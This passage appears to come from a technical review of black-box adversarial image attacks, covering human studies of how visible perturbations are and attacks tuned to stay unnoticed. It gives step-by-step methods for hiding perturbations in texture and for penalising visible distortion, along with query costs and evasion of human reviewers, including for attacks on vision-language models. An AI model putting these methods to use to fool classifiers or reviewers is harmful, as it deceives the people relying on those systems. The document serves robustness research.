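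*Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks* (Li and Chen, 2020) describes the visible patterns that several attacks produce. SignHunter leaves horizontal stripes, and Square Attack leaves vertical ones. The bandit method makes the image look noisy, especially where the background is plain, and attacks that use large tiles cover the image with regular patches of colour.

Their measurements on Inception-v3 show that the norm leaves out much of this. SignHunter and Square Attack both change nearly every pixel value by the full limit, so at the same ε their perturbations have almost the same l2 norm. But SignHunter's images had an average SSIM of 0.84 and an LPIPS of 0.12, compared with 0.72 and 0.27 for Square Attack. The two scores can also rank attacks differently. The bandit method's SSIM of 0.66 was worse than Square Attack's, but its LPIPS of 0.20 was better.

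### What people notice

In the most recent trial, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed participants 25 altered and 25 clean images in random order and asked them to label each one as altered or clean. Their paper, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, is about attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, put each altered photograph of a face next to its original. For each of three noise budgets, 26 volunteers judged 30 pairs and said which image was altered, or that the two were the same. The table gives the share of altered images that people identified.

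| Task | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image at a time (Zhao and colleagues) | – | 27.4% | 42% |
| Next to the original (Xu, Kamath and colleagues) | 35% | 60.8% | 88.3% |

Both trials used optimised perturbations, not random noise. Zhao and colleagues computed theirs on surrogate models to make the target model describe a different picture. The face perturbations stop image generators from learning a person's appearance. Random noise with the same ε could be easier or harder to see.

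Much of the difference between the rows is probably due to the task, since comparing an image directly with the original makes small changes easier to find. A reviewer at a real service rarely has the original, so the first row is closer to an attacker's situation. The 42% in that row still understates how much people could see. At ε = 16/255 they called only 2% of the clean images altered, so when they called an image altered, they were nearly always right. Across clean and altered images, they labelled 70% correctly at 16/255 and 60% at 8/255, where guessing would give 50%.

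In the face study, every pair contained an altered image, so a volunteer who saw no difference and answered "the same" was always wrong. Some of the correct answers at 4/255 may therefore reflect real detection, although the paper treats the 35% as guessing because it is close to the rate expected by chance among three answers. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, also found that people almost always missed the smallest perturbations and noticed stronger ones more consistently.

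A second trial by Zhao and colleagues compared four attacks at ε = 16/255. They gave ten participants 40 altered images, told them that exactly half were altered, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. Participants picked 84% of the images from an attack called AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA and about 30% from each of the other two. These percentages rank the attacks by visibility but aren't detection rates, because the instructions forced the average to 50%. The results still show that norms are a poor guide to visibility, since AnyAttack's perturbations had a slightly smaller l2 norm than those of SSA-CWA, yet people picked them far more often.

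Whether an alteration looks suspicious is a harder question, and these trials didn't test it. The nearest evidence comes from *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), in which 36 people compared 31 altered images with their originals. They gave 1 point if they saw no difference, 2 if they saw one that wasn't annoying and 3 if it was annoying. The average stayed below 2 for changes of up to 8 brightness steps and exceeded 2.5 at 16 and 32 steps, which means that more than half of those ratings were "annoying". These ratings don't measure suspicion, because a viewer may dislike a grainy picture without suspecting an attack, and may become suspicious of a faint but regular pattern.

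### Naming the object in noise

People are very good at recognising what a perturbed image shows. For *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 349 online participants looked at original and altered MNIST images and said whether each was a digit and, if so, which one. They could still recognise the great majority of the altered digits.

Random noise once reduced networks' accuracy much more than people's. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) tested people and three networks of that time on the same task, using images with uniform noise added. People saw each image for a fifth of a second. At a moderate noise level, the networks' accuracy dropped sharply while people's barely changed. Dodge and Karam likewise found that people classified noisy and blurred images more accurately than networks did. This gap lets a blind attacker use strong noise, since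 the classifier fails long before the object becomes unrecognisable to people.

In *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), training networks on distorted images brought them close to human accuracy at most distortion levels, though people still did better at the highest ones.

*LAION-C* (2025) reports that the best vision models now match or slightly surpass people on distorted images, in contrast to studies such as *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), in which people were far ahead. The distortions in *LAION-C* include mosaics, occlusion and changes in brightness, so they are not a direct test of random noise. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), from October, added grain at several strengths to images for ten commercially hosted vision-language models. The grain changed each model's accuracy far less than the models differed from one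 another. However, the tasks tested spatial and physical reasoning, not object naming.

Given these results, moderate noise probably causes fewer errors in current models than it did in 2017. Blind sampling could still work, because the results measure average accuracy and an attacker can keep trying new random perturbations.

### Attacks that minimise visible distortion

An attacker can include visibility in the search. Calculating SSIM or LPIPS takes no queries, because the attacker has both the original and the altered image. Extra queries are needed only to find a less visible change that still causes a misclassification.

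Li and Chen minimise the margin plus a visibility penalty, λ × (1 − SSIM), where λ sets the penalty's weight. Their attack also learns the distribution it samples from. In the version they recommend, each pixel can change by −ε, 0 or +ε, with probabilities that start out equal. Each step redraws a square of about 1% of the pixels. If the new total is lower than the best so far, the attack raises the probabilities of the values it drew, and if the total is higher, it lowers them.

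The table gives results for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images, ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries.

| Penalty weight λ | Success rate | SSIM | LPIPS | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.909 | 0.099 | 356 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.924 | 0.081 | 401 |
| 100 | 97.4% | 0.964 | 0.051 | 1,395 |
| 200 | 92.2% | 0.975 | 0.040 | 2,534 |
| Adjusted by a search during the attack | 100% | 0.991 | 0.009 | 7,678 |

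A small penalty adds almost no queries, but the least visible perturbations take about 19 times as many queries as those at λ = 10. At Google's price, that raises the cost of attacking an image from about 60 cents to $11.50. On the same network, Square Attack took only 62 queries and reached an SSIM of 0.72.

Much of the improvement over Square Attack comes from Li and Chen's attack being able to leave pixels unchanged. Even with no penalty (λ = 0), their attack has an SSIM of 0.909. When they added the penalty with λ = 10 to Square Attack on Inception-v3, its SSIM rose only from 0.72 to 0.74, because Square Attack can only rearrange the signs of its changes.

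Li and Chen also replaced the learned distribution with a normal one whose mean and variance the attack adjusts. At λ = 10, SSIM fell from 0.924 to 0.882, and the number of queries rose slightly, from 401 to 426. They conclude that the best distribution may not be Gaussian and that an attacker should let it take any form. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the test doesn't show that normal noise is more visible than other independent noise of equal s. The normal version can't give a pixel a substantial chance of staying exactly the same. Its colour difference was also eight times as large, which suggests that it shifted hues more.

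Li and Chen checked the scores with ten people, each of whom compared 100 pairs of adversarial images. The participants found the new attack's image less distorted than the competing attack's in 82.1% of comparisons and equally distorted in 10.0%. This result applies only to the resource-intensive version with the adjusted λ.

Another experiment perturbed only the background and left every pixel in the box around the object intact. The attack still succeeded on 93.8% of images against ResNet-50, but it took 3,775 queries on average, compared with 401 when the whole image was perturbed. SSIM was almost the same (0.931 against 0.924). The main benefit is that a person can name the object as easily as before.

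#### Hiding changes in texture

Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual quality-preserving black-box attack against deep learning image classifiers*, choose where to make changes before they query the classifier. Their attack works like this:

1. Calculate how strongly SSIM would react to a change in each pixel value, and keep the 66% with the weakest reaction. These lie mostly along edges and in textured areas.
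2. Pick 20 of them at random and draw a change of one brightness step up or down for each, with the same sign for all colours of a pixel.
3. Query the image with these changes added and with them subtracted.
4. Keep the better version if it brings the classifier closer to the target class. Otherwise draw again, and after 20 failed attempts accept a change anyway, to escape local minima.

The classifier also tends to rely on the textured areas that hide the changes, so restricting the attack to them can make it more successful as well as harder to see. In a preliminary test on a face-recognition system, the attack succeeded on 72.0% of images when it chose among all the pixels and on 94.2% when it chose among the 66%. An attack counted as a failure if SSIM fell below 0.95.

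On CIFAR-10, the attack targeted the class with the lowest score and had to raise that class's confidence above 0.9. It succeeded on 98.6% of images, using an average of 1,593 queries. The SSIM was 0.989 and the PSNR was 39.8 decibels, which means a typical change of less than three brightness steps. In the main face-recognition test, the attack had a success rate of 95.8% and took 13,400 queries. These query counts are not comparable with Li and Chen's, because a targeted attack on the least likely class is much harder than an untargeted one.

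Without rounding to whole brightness steps or an SSIM limit, NES took about as many queries on CIFAR-10, 1,495, but its PSNR was only 27.6 decibels. Better image quality therefore need not require more queries, although this version of NES was not designed to preserve it. With rounding and an SSIM limit of 0.95, NES succeeded on only 8.7% of images, which Gragnaniello and colleagues attribute mainly to the rounding.

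### Plain noise under a visibility limit

In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) tested how often hard-to-see noise fools object detectors, which, unlike classifiers, draw a labelled box around each object they find. The attacks tried to remove a box, change its label or add a false one. They report that plain noise and noise aimed at the edges of the box rarely succeeded more than 10% of the time at low distortion.

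The detailed results are even worse for plain noise. The table gives success rates on the detector YOLO with LPIPS limited to 0.05.

| Noise | Remove the box | Change the label | Add a false box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, over the whole image | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Around the edges of the box | 10.0% | 4.4% | 23.1% |
| On pixels important to the detection (best version) | 32.7% | 21.8% | 53.3% |

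Most of the visible change from plain noise falls on pixels that hardly affect the detection. The test varied the strength of the noise, so an attacker who also tried thousands of new random samples at the best strength might do better. The rates don't apply directly to classifiers, because a detector scores many possible boxes and a single high enough score produces a false detection.

Navaratnarajah and colleagues also confined Square Attack to the important pixels. When the goal was to add a false box, this lowered the average LPIPS from 0.029 to 0.011 and the average number of queries from 107 to 23, but the success rate fell from 79.2% to 70.4%. The 23 queries don't include those used to find the important pixels, which took about 2,125 per image, roughly 20 times as many as the ordinary attack needed in total.
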